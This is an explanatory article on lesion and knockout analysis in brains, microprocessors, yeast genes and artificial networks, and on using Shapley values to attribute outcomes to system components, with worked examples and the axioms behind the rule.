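# Lesion analysis and Shapley-value attribution of outcomes to system components

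## Parts, outcomes and knockouts

Lesion analysis is a method for finding out what the parts of a system do. An investigator damages, removes or silences a part and records what the system then does worse or can no longer do. Neurologists use the method on brains, geneticists on cells, and computer scientists on artificial neural networks. The results are easy to misread because parts can compensate for, depend on or inhibit one another. Some researchers therefore remove parts in many combinations and summarize the measurements with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

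The classic case is that of a fifty-year-old man named Leborgne, who came onto the surgical ward of the Bicêtre hospital in Paris with a gangrenous leg on 11 April 1861. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* recounts that he came from a teacher's family and had very likely gone to school. He had made hat forms for a living until he lost his speech at about thirty. For the twenty-one years since, he had answered almost every question with the syllable *tan*. Paul Broca, the surgeon on the ward, found that Leborgne understood nearly everything. When asked how long he had lived at Bicêtre, Leborgne opened his left hand four times and then held up one finger to indicate twenty-one years.

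A colleague, Ernest Auburtin, had just defended the theory that speech is located in the frontal lobes, and had promised to give it up if anyone showed him a well-described case of this kind without frontal damage. Broca invited him to look at Leborgne and say in advance where the damage would be. Auburtin said the disease must have started in a frontal lobe. Leborgne died on 17 April, and a day later Broca found a fluid-filled cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left half of the brain, about three quarters of it in the frontal lobe.

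Leborgne's case was messy evidence. By the end of his life he had also lost the use of his right arm and leg, his sight was failing, and no part of either hemisphere was completely sound. Broca therefore compared the order of the symptoms with the likely order of the damage. Loss of speech had been Leborgne's only symptom for ten years before the paralysis began. The destruction was worst in the third frontal convolution (one of the folds of the brain's surface), so the disease had probably started there and only later reached the deeper structure that Broca blamed for the paralysis. He concluded that the early frontal damage had caused the loss of speech. He called a frontal location for speech "extremely probable" and left open which fold, if any single one, was responsible.

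Broca went further that same year after a second patient, Lelong, who could say only five words and had damage in roughly the same place. *Paul Broca's historic cases* (Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, 2007) quotes his conclusion that an intact third frontal convolution "seems indispensable" to articulate speech. According to *Language and language disorders*, Broca summed up his conclusions in 1865, and just over a decade later the neurologist David Ferrier wrote that thousands of other cases had confirmed the link between this fold and the loss of speech.

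Broca's problem is an instance of a general question: how much of what a system does is due to each of its parts? Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) asked this question about yeast genes in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, and they use "knockout" for the removal of a gene, an enzyme, a neuron or a brain area.

### Terms

A component, or part, is anything in the system that an investigator can remove or disturb separately. The outcome score is the number that measures what the system achieves, such as points in a game or a mark on a language test. A knockout is any removal or silencing of a component, called a lesion in a brain and an ablation in an artificial neural network. The deficit is the resulting fall in the outcome score. If a network scores 337 points at an arcade game when intact and 300 with one neuron silenced, the deficit is 37.

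The remaining terms allow for more than one knockout at a time. A coalition is the set of components left working when the others are knocked out. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies this game theory term to stroke patients, whose coalition is the set of brain regions that the stroke left intact. The coalition score, written v(S), is the outcome score when only the components in the set S work. So v(AB) is the score with parts A and B both working, v(A) is the score with B knocked out, and v(none) is the score with both knocked out. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, which means four for two parts and 1,024 for ten. Broca examined only the last of the handful of coalitions that Leborgne's brain passed through as the softening spread.

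The score with all listed components knocked out, v(none), need not be zero, because the list seldom covers the whole system and the unlisted parts keep working.

### Four two-part systems

Four two-part systems are enough to show most of the difficulties in this field. Each system has a score from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (full performance).

Two pumps empty a flooded cellar through separate hoses. Pump A moves 60 litres a minute and pump B moves 40, and the score is the total flow as a fraction of 100 litres a minute. This is the additive pair, because neither pump affects the other's flow.

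The series pair is a torch that takes two batteries end to end. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so the torch gives no light with one battery or with none.

In the backup pair, a picture hangs from two hooks, each strong enough to hold it alone. The score is 1 if the picture stays up.

In the brake pair, part A restrains part B, which would otherwise disrupt the outcome. For example, someone is on the telephone in an office with a loud ventilation fan, and the score is 1 if the caller can hear them. Part B is the fan, and part A is a silencer on it. With both in place, the call goes well. With the fan but no silencer, the noise drowns out the call. Without the fan, the room is quiet whether or not the silencer is there. So v(none) is 1, because the telephone, which carries the call, is not one of the two parts under study and remains when both are removed.

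| System | Everyday version | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair | Pumps A and B empty a cellar | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Series pair | Batteries A and B light a torch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup pair | Hooks A and B hold up a picture | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake pair | Silencer A restrains noisy fan B during a call | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Larger systems mix these relations. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, in which everyone depends on the conductor, the string players cover for a missing colleague, and a bad player adds errors that disappear when he is absent.

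### Needed, enough, or a share

People who report a knockout tend to say that the part "matters" for the function, or that the function "depends on" it. These phrases can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that the part is needed, meaning that the system fails without it even when everything else is intact. Each battery is needed in this sense, but neither hook is. A lesion tests this claim more directly than it tests any other. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, count this as the method's advantage over brain scans that record activity, since a region can be active during a task that doesn't need it.

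Broca's claim that the region is "indispensable" for speech has not held up well. He had kept both patients' brains whole for a museum instead of dissecting them. When Dronkers and her colleagues scanned them with MRI, they found that the damage ran much deeper than he could have seen, and that in both men it reached a large bundle of fibres connecting the front and back of the brain. They also point out that damage confined to what is now called Broca's area usually disturbs speech for only a few weeks. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to the white matter near that fibre bundle predicted which of them had lasting trouble speaking, and damage to Broca's area added nothing to the prediction. Pracar, Biondo and colleagues (2025),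 in *The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia*, started with 39 people who had the chronic, halting speech of Broca's aphasia and mapped the tissue that at least 80% of them had lost. That tissue covered less than 4% of any subdivision of Broca's area.

*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports that surgeons can remove Broca's area without causing Broca's aphasia, yet electrically stimulating it in healthy tissue can stop a person mid-speech. This is probably because the area takes part in ordinary speech, but other regions can take over when it is gone. If so, whether the area counts as necessary for speech depends on how long after the damage speech is tested.

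Another claim is that the part is enough, meaning that the system works with that part alone. Each hook is enough, but neither battery is. The claim is informative only if the system fails when all the listed parts are out. In the brake pair, v(A) is 1, but v(none) is also 1, so it would be odd to say that the silencer is enough for a telephone call.

Auburtin's position in 1861 was closer to this claim than to Broca's. He held that loss of speech is a sure sign of frontal damage, although a frontal lesion might spare speech by missing the part of the lobe that mattered. It follows that a patient with intact frontal lobes keeps the faculty of speech whatever else is injured, at least if the rest of their intelligence is preserved. This is close to claiming that the frontal lobes are sufficient for speech. It does not imply that any particular fold is necessary, and the two men could have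 been right or wrong independently.

The most ambitious claim is that a part accounts for a certain share of the outcome. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) explains such shares using a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scores 337 points on average, so a part with a Shapley value of 80 accounts for a little under a quarter of its performance. Nobody would dispute the shares of the two pumps, because the water from each can be measured at the end of its own hose. The contributions of the torch's batteries and the picture's hooks can't be measured separately, so dividing the credit requires a rule that the measurements don't supply. Since the batteries are interchangeable, and so are the hooks, an even-handed rule would presumably give each of them one half. But the torch needs both batteries, while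 either hook can hold the picture alone, and someone who knew only that a part's share was one half could not tell which of these situations it was in.

### What a study has to decide first

All of these claims depend on a table of scores like the one above, and anyone filling in such a table must first make some decisions that the system does not determine.

Investigators have to decide how to divide the system into parts. Phrenologists had assigned mental faculties to bumps on the skull, and the more careful physicians of Broca's day recorded a lesion's position in centimetres from the front of the brain. Broca objected that a single frontal fold runs from just above the eye socket back past the middle of the lobe, so two lesions several centimetres apart may have destroyed the same fold. Known cases that looked scattered when measured in centimetres might therefore agree when sorted by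 fold. Today, investigators face the same decision when they choose a brain atlas. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues used nine atlas regions, and had to decide how many of the healthy brains used to build the atlas must agree before a point counts as inside a region. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses 150 regions and adds one more for "the rest of the brain", in case something outside the list contributes. The borders of regions also change over time. Lelong's lesion covered only the rear portion of what anatomists now call Broca's area, so a conclusion about "Broca's area" depends partly on where anatomists draw its borders.

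Even in an artificial network, where the wiring is known exactly, the researcher has to choose what counts as a part. Fakhar and Hilgetag treated neurons as the parts in one analysis and the connections between them in another. Silencing a neuron also cuts all its connections, so the two analyses use different knockouts, and there is no reason to expect their results to match.

A part's measured contribution also depends on which outcome is scored. To measure speech, Gajardo-Vidal and her colleagues gave each patient one minute to describe a picture, counted the appropriate words, subtracted the wrong ones and added marks for grammar and speed. Patients who cannot recognise the objects in the picture will also do badly, so the researchers corrected for performance on a silent picture-matching test, though they concede that no pure measure of speech exists. They also tested people at least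 three months after the stroke, which by itself excludes the temporary loss of speech that Dronkers and colleagues describe. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording knocked out the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and scored whether the chip could still start a given video game. This yes-or-no score cannot register a game that starts and then runs badly. Deutscher and colleagues scored the growth of a simulated yeast cell and, separately, its capacity to make each of the substances it is built from, so each gene has many scores. The office fan is a nuisance if the outcome scored is the telephone call, but the most useful thing in the room if it is fresh air.

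Something always takes the removed part's place, and the choice of what that should be is the easiest decision to overlook. In Leborgne's skull, fluid seeped in as the tissue dissolved. In an artificial network, the investigator has to choose a number to replace the silenced neuron's activity, such as zero or its usual average. The torch also involves a choice. If one battery is removed and its slot is left empty, the light goes out, as with the series pair in the table. If a strip of metal bridges the slot, the remaining battery lights the bulb dimly, so v(A) is greater than zero even though the same battery is missing from the same torch.

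## What a single knockout shows and what it misses

Most lesion studies knock out one component at a time and leave everything else working. The result for component i is its deficit:

deficit of i = v(all) − v(all but i)

Here v(all) is the score of the intact system and v(all but i) is the score with only i knocked out. For ten parts, computing every deficit takes eleven scores instead of the 1,024 in the full table. The deficits for the four two-part systems are below, next to the difference the two parts together make to the score.

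| System | Deficit of A | Deficit of B | Sum of deficits | v(AB) − v(none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake pair (silencer A, fan B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single knockout correctly measures a pump's contribution only in the additive pair. Stopping pump A reduces the flow by 60 litres a minute whether or not pump B is running, so it doesn't matter that the investigator tested A only with B running.

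In the series pair, removing either battery puts out the whole light, so the same light counts once for each battery and the deficits add up to twice the actual light. The excess grows with the number of parts. If twenty lamps are wired so that one failure darkens the whole string, each lamp has a deficit of 1, and the deficits add up to 20.

The hooks have the opposite problem. Removing either one produces a deficit of 0 because the other still holds the picture, so an investigator who removed only one hook at a time would conclude that neither holds it up.

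The silencer's deficit of 1 is correct, because removing the silencer ruins the call. But the silencer only prevents the fan from spoiling the call, so reading the deficit as a contribution would wrongly suggest that the silencer carries the call. The fan causes all the trouble but gets a deficit of 0, because the silencer is still in place when the investigator removes the fan.

Single knockouts don't measure v(none), the score with both components removed. Suppose the picture hangs from a third hook, and A and B are spare nails beside it. Removing either nail changes nothing, just as with the two hooks, and only removing both would distinguish the cases. Similarly, a telephone and an unplugged lamp have the same deficits as the silencer and the fan.

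A part can also have a deficit of 0 because it affects the outcome by two routes that cancel out. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) describes a small circuit in which one neuron inhibits both an output neuron and a second neuron, which also inhibits the output neuron. Silencing the first neuron removes its inhibition of the output neuron but strengthens the second neuron's, so the output may stay the same.

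### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that a single deficit is weak evidence, though they worried mainly about a different weakness. Temporal lobe lesions impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This might mean that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, or that they serve both senses and the visual task is easier to disrupt.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). He suggested looking for a second lesion, somewhere else, that impairs touch and spares vision. Finding one would rule out the possibility that one task is simply more fragile than the other. Teuber called this pattern double dissociation and thought "conclusive proof" of specialised function required it.

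Two patients with memory impairments are a famous example. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. The patient KF, who had a head injury further back on the left side, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term storage. Under that theory, a patient like KF should not exist, as the psychologist Tim Shallice said when he first heard of the case. The two cases helped replace it with a theory that includes a second route into long-term memory.

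Shallice later showed how a double dissociation could arise from a single system. Performance on one task might hold up under slight damage and then collapse, while performance on another declines steadily. A patient with slight damage might then score 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with severe damage 10 and 30. Each patient does better on a different task, although both have damage to the same system. To guard against this, Shallice required each patient to score higher than the other on one task, which this pair fails because the first patient scores higher on both. Even a pair that meets this requirement doesn't prove that the tasks use separate parts, because both tasks may use the same two parts, with each depending more on a different one. Davies concludes that a double dissociation can shift support from one theory to another, as it did with HM and KF, but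 is never a proof.

These repairs do not close the original gap. A double dissociation consists of four deficits, from two lesions and two tasks, and each lesion occurs in an otherwise intact brain. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore class it as a single-knockout method. For example, suppose two offices each have a noisy fan and a silencer for it. Removing either silencer ruins calls in that office only. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though neither silencer carries calls.

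### A microprocessor with one transistor missing

Single knockouts might work better if an investigator could make them cleanly and make every one of them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes such an experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

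Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. According to Communications of the ACM, removing any one of another 186 stopped only one game, and removing any one of another 200 stopped two, though the four counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has. For any single game, at least 1,560 transistors each have a deficit of 1, so the deficits add up to at least 1,560 although the game itself counts for only 1. The deficits of the series pair also add up to more than the outcome, but by much less.

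The 186 are easy to misinterpret. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is a Donkey Kong transistor because removing it stops only Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the chip's designers did not assign any of them to a game. A transistor that only one game needs presumably serves an operation that the other two games don't use while starting. With a different set of games, the list of "specific" transistors would probably change.

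Fakhar and Hilgetag cite this result as a reason to knock out several parts at once. It supports that less than it may seem to, because an investigator who removed transistors in pairs and scored the same three games would still be describing adders in terms of games. Jonas and Kording suggested changing the outcome, for example by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, so that a failure would point to the circuit for that operation. They doubt neuroscientists can often do the equivalent, since hardly any behaviour draws on a single aspect of the brain.

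Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison. Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called it "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have spare circuits, respond variably, rewire themselves as they learn and have no software separate from their hardware. But spare circuits hardly support the case for single lesions, because they produce deficits of 0.

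The point about software is stronger. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that the games are programs running on a general-purpose machine, so the fair test would have been whether the damaged chip could still compute. It adds that brain lesions very often remove specific abilities, which we would not expect if the brain were a general-purpose machine.

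Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares the chip with zebrafish larvae. When researchers destroyed small groups of the larvae's neurons with a laser, the fish usually still swam, but more weakly or more often. One lesion that made them swim more often was in an area thought to be important for swimming. Benster also notes that Jonas and Kording only removed parts. Someone who could set a transistor's inputs and watch its output would soon learn what it does, and could build on that to work out how an adder works.

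Jonas and Kording agree that one should be wary of generalising from chips to brains, but they see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains. Their experiment can't settle whether they would, but it shows that a researcher can have a complete set of clean, accurate single knockouts and still know almost nothing about how the system works.

### A second lesion that restores sight

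Experiments on cats that James Sprague published in 1966 provide the clearest evidence that single lesions can mislead in a real brain. Sprague removed a large area at the back of the cortex on one side, and the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their visual field. He then made a second lesion on the other side of the brain, in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps to turn the eyes and head towards things. The cats could again detect things in the blind half, turn towards them and locate them. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi had the same effect. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes the recovery as partial. This is now known as the Sprague effect, the standard example of a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores a function that the first one impaired.

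The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the side of the first lesion was physically intact but not working. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* explains that damage to the visual cortex also disables this colliculus through diaschisis, the loss of function in an undamaged region because of damage elsewhere. According to *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments*, the colliculus has lost its normal input from the cortex, and signals crossing from the other side upset the balance between the two colliculi. Sprague hypothesized that these signals suppress the disabled colliculus, and that the second lesion removes them and lets it work again.

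This is roughly a brake pair, in which the cortex restrains the opposite colliculus. A cat needs the visual cortex on one side to notice things on the other only while the opposite colliculus is working. An investigator who stopped after the first lesion would have missed that condition. The cortex presumably does more than restrain the colliculus, because sight did not return in full after the second lesion.

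It is less clear that the mechanism exists in primates. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* reports an experiment that silenced the relay carrying signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Neurons in the colliculus on that side stopped responding to visual stimuli, and silencing the opposite colliculus as well did not restore the responses. This counts against simply extending Sprague's account to primates. However, the researchers recorded neurons during temporary silencing, while Sprague observed cats' behavior after permanent damage.

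In monkeys the colliculus can also act as a backup. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which destroying the colliculus alone did not stop the animals detecting spots of light. Destroying the primary visual cortex alone did stop them, but the ability gradually returned over a month or two. Destroying both left the animals completely blind in the parts of the visual field that both lesions affected. Much of the recovered sight therefore depended on the colliculus, which destroying the colliculus alone did not reveal.

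Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models of the brain's orienting systems that reproduced paradoxical effects of this kind. Their analysis showed why neither single nor double dissociations give reliable conclusions in such systems. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* points out that a reliable conclusion would strictly require every combination of lesions. Making all of those combinations in cats is not possible.

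### Yeast genes, singly and in groups

Geneticists have come closer to that ideal with baker's yeast. They have deleted its roughly 6,000 genes one at a time, and about 80% of the deletions had no effect on survival or growth in several environments, according to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*.

It is unlikely that four fifths of the genes do nothing. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, found that a gene can look dispensable because a duplicate gene does the same job, because the cell has another chemical pathway to the same product, or because the gene is inactive under the test conditions. Double knockouts can reveal the first two causes, but the third requires testing under different conditions. When researchers exposed yeast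 to a large collection of chemicals and stresses, they found that it needed nearly every gene for optimal growth in at least one condition.

Geneticists look for backups by deleting two genes at once. Michael Costanzo and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants for *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016). The cells did worse than expected from the two single mutations in about 550,000 cases, and better than expected in about 350,000. The most extreme of the worse cases are synthetic lethal pairs, in which the cell survives losing either gene but dies if it loses both, like the picture on its two hooks. The better cases include pairs that resemble the torch, where removing the second battery does no further harm because the light is already out.

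Together these interactions make up about 4% of the double mutants, and synthetic lethal pairs are rarer still. Deutscher and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested about 600,000 pairs and found about 4,000 of them lethal. Those 4,000 pairs involved about 1,000 genes, almost all of which had looked non-essential on their own. Deutscher and colleagues acknowledge that one could still defend single knockouts on the grounds that backups are uncommon and that a gene with a backup is arguably less important, since a cell seldom loses both by chance.

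Pairwise knockouts also miss any function that has more than two backups. In a computer model of yeast metabolism, Deutscher and colleagues had earlier found that only 13% of genes were essential on their own, while 74% contributed when they allowed for multiple knockouts. Their 2008 study used the Shapley value to combine the results of knockouts in a model with 619 genes. Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, and multiple knockouts identified 215. However, those 131 genes accounted for about 95% of the total contribution.

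For growth, single knockouts missed many genes, but those genes together contributed little. Single knockouts did much worse when the outcome was production of one substance the cell is built from. For some substances, they found only a fifth of the contributing genes, which together accounted for about 40% of the total contribution. Deutscher and colleagues attribute the difference to growth requiring all of these substances at once. A gene that is indispensable for any one of them is therefore indispensable for growth, and single knockouts find such genes easily.

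The model contained about 200,000 sets of four genes that were lethal to knock out together, although knocking out any smaller group within a set was not. As sets get larger, the lethal ones become more numerous but make up a smaller fraction of all possible sets, so searching for them one by one soon becomes impractical. Even a complete list would not show how much each gene contributes to growth.

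## The Shapley value of a component

The usual way to reduce a table of coalition scores to one number per part comes from economics, where the same problem arises when partners have to divide a profit they earned together. Each smaller group of partners could have earned something without the rest.

If a group paid each partner the deficit, which is what the group would lose if that partner left, it could owe more than its whole profit. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value* that this happens when every partner is indispensable, like the batteries in the torch, because each could then claim the whole profit.

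The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953) proposed a different rule in *A value for n-person games*, which measures how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. He assumed that the players cooperate, that they can pass their winnings to one another, and that a list of what each coalition can earn describes the game adequately. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied this rule to knockouts in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. The components are the players, and a coalition's earnings are its coalition score.

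### Adding the parts one at a time

Suppose an investigator starts with every part knocked out and restores them one by one until the system is whole. Each part changes the score when it comes back. That change is its marginal contribution to the coalition of parts already working, and it can depend on which parts came back earlier. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order:

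Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

Here n! is the number of orders in which n parts can come back, which is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten.

Within any order, the changes add up to v(all) − v(none), because each change starts from the score where the previous one ended. The averages therefore add up to the same total. Game theorists usually set v(none) to zero, since a coalition without members earns nothing. In a knockout study v(none) may be well above zero, so it has to stay in the formula.

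Many orders put the same coalition in place before part i arrives, so the average can also run over coalitions:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of w(S) × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

w(S) = s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here, s is the number of parts in S. These parts can arrive in s! orders, and the parts that follow i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. The weight is thus the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, interprets w(S) as the probability that exactly the parts in S are already working when i returns, if the parts return in random order.

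*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the same weight as 1 divided by n times the number of coalitions that have s members and leave out i. A part is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each coalition size receives 1/n of the total weight, and the coalitions of that size share it equally. With ten parts, the single coalition of all nine others has a weight of 1/10, and each of the 126 coalitions of four others has a weight of 1/1,260.

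A single knockout of i measures what i adds to the coalition of all the other parts. In a system of n parts, the resulting deficit is one term in the Shapley value of i, with weight 1/n. For a ten-part system, the other nine tenths of the weight falls on coalitions that a single knockout of i does not test.

### Shares in the two-part systems

Two parts can be added in only two orders, so a part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The amount it adds when it comes second is its deficit.

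| System | A first | A second | B first | B second | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake pair (silencer A, fan B) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each pump's share equals its deficit. The batteries' deficits add up to 2 and the hooks' to 0, but each pair's shares add up to 1, which is the outcome the pair produces.

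The batteries and the hooks have the same shares, although their deficits are opposite. Averaging over both positions removes this difference, and only a separate measure, the interaction term, shows it.

In the brake pair, the fan's Shapley value is −0.5, which reflects the harm that single knockouts missed. If the fan is added first, it ruins the call, and adding the silencer then restores it. If the silencer is added first, neither part changes anything. The shares add up to 0 because the call goes equally well with both parts or with neither. The silencer's +0.5 is the average of its effects in the two orders, +1 when it follows the fan and 0 when it comes first, so it does not mean that the silencer is responsible for half of the call's success.

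Kaufman and colleagues found a negative share in a real nervous system. They reanalysed experiments in which other researchers had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The outcome score was the number of times a worm reached the peak of an attractive chemical, minus the number of times it reached a control spot on the opposite side of the plate. One pair, called ASH, had a negative share, meaning that worms would on average score higher without it. This agrees with later experiments in which ASH helped worms avoid toxic chemicals. However, the worms had been tested with only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs, and Kaufman and colleagues estimated the other scores with a statistical model.

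### One indispensable part and two backups

An exit sign has a lamp (A) and two power supplies, the mains (B) and a battery (C). The sign lights up if the lamp works and at least one supply works. The score is 1 if the sign is lit and 0 otherwise. The three components can be added in six orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
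| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The single deficits are 1 for the lamp and 0 for each power supply. They correctly show that the sign needs its lamp, but wrongly suggest that it needs no power. The Shapley value of each supply is 1/6.

This system also shows why the weights have to be uneven. The lamp adds 1 to three of the four coalitions it can join, and each supply adds 1 to one of its four. Counting all coalitions equally would give shares of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than the sign's total output.

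A backup's share depends partly on how many indispensable parts the system has. Each hook gets 1/2, as much as an indispensable battery. The exit sign's supplies get less because they share the credit with a lamp that the sign cannot work without. As a system gains more indispensable parts, each backup gets less relative to each of them. With nine indispensable parts and one backup pair, the formula gives each indispensable part 12/110 and each backup 1/110. Deutscher and colleagues report that redundant yeast genes received small but non-zero values, and they find this reasonable because such a gene adds little while its backup is intact. The number of indispensable parts probably also helps to explain why backups took so little of the total for growth in the yeast model, where 101 genes were essential.

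Narahari works through the same system with money. Player 1 can earn 300 with the help of either player 2 or player 3, and the Shapley shares are 200, 50 and 50. Players 1 and 2 together receive 250, but they could earn 300 without player 3. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues, 2025) claims that Shapley shares leave no player with a reason to break away, which this example contradicts. Narahari notes that the shares need not be stable in this sense. The only stable division here gives player 1 everything, as would a division based on single deficits. Components cannot choose to leave a system, so the instability does no harm in a knockout study, but stability is not a reason to prefer Shapley shares.

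Shapley values in larger systems can sometimes be calculated without listing every order. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. Suppose the parties enter the chamber one by one. The large party turns a losing group into a winning one only if it enters third or fourth, because two or three small parties have fewer than 51 votes without it and more than 51 with it. It enters third or fourth in a third of all orders, so its share is 1/3. The small parties split the rest equally, at 2/15 each. Each party's single deficit is 0, because the others can still pass the law without it.

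### Four axioms

Shapley did not justify the formula by appealing to orders of arrival. He listed properties that a fair division should have and proved that only one rule has them all. In the version that Serrano gives, translated to components, there are four of these axioms:

1. The shares add up to v(all) − v(none).
2. Two parts get equal shares if they are interchangeable, meaning that each adds the same amount as the other to every coalition that contains neither.
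3. A part that never changes the score of any coalition gets zero.
4. If an outcome score is the sum of two other scores, a part's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

Each axiom excludes a rule that someone might propose. Using the deficits as shares breaks the axiom about the total, as the torch and the picture show. Fakhar and colleagues describe an orchestra that splits its takings equally among its members. An equal split among components would give credit to a part that does nothing. Adding the parts in one fixed order would give all the credit for the picture to whichever hook came first, although the hooks are interchangeable.

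Dividing the total equally among only the parts that make some difference satisfies the first three axioms but breaks the fourth. The two pumps would get 0.5 each for the total flow. If the investigator instead scored the flow from each hose separately and added up each pump's shares, pump A would get 0.6 and pump B 0.4, because each pump affects only its own hose.

Narahari explains the fourth axiom with a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expectation before the toss should equal the average of the player's expectations after winning and after losing it, weighted by the probability of each. Serrano considers this the axiom least related to fairness and calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. Its use for system components is disputed. It also covers only scores that are sums, which excludes the growth of yeast, since yeast needs many substances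 at once.

Of the four axioms, only the one about parts that change nothing refers, even indirectly, to marginal contributions. As Serrano points out, it is therefore surprising that the only rule that satisfies all four is an average of marginal contributions.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

The averaging rule has all four properties. The changes in each order add up to the right total, the formula ignores the parts' names, a part that changes nothing adds zero in every order, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages. It is harder to show that no other rule has all four. Narahari proves this using very simple systems in which a fixed set of parts has to work together.

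We first subtract v(none) from every score, so that the system scores zero when no part works. Suppose a system scores some number c when every part in a set D works, and zero otherwise. Parts outside D never change the score, so they get nothing. Parts inside D are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must add up to c. If D has d parts, each gets c/d. The first three axioms allow no other division. The torch is a system of this kind, with both batteries in D and c equal to 1.

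Any table of scores is a sum of such systems, and the number c for each one can be found by starting with the smallest coalitions. For a single part, c is the part's score on its own. For a pair, c is the pair's score minus the numbers for its two members. For three parts, c is their score minus the numbers for every single part and every pair among them, and so on up to the whole system. Narahari shows that only one set of numbers reproduces a given table. The fourth axiom requires each part's share to be the sum of its shares in these simple systems, so any rule that satisfies all four axioms must give the same answer.

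The exit sign's score equals that of a system that needs A and B, plus that of one that needs A and C, minus that of one that needs all three. Without the subtraction, the score would be 2 when everything works. The lamp (A) gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each supply (B and C) gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as in the list of orders. For the picture, the numbers are 1 for each hook alone and −1 for the two together, so each hook gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the telephone call, they are −1 for the fan alone and +1 for the fan and silencer together, so the fan gets −1 + 1/2 = −1/2 and the silencer gets 1/2.

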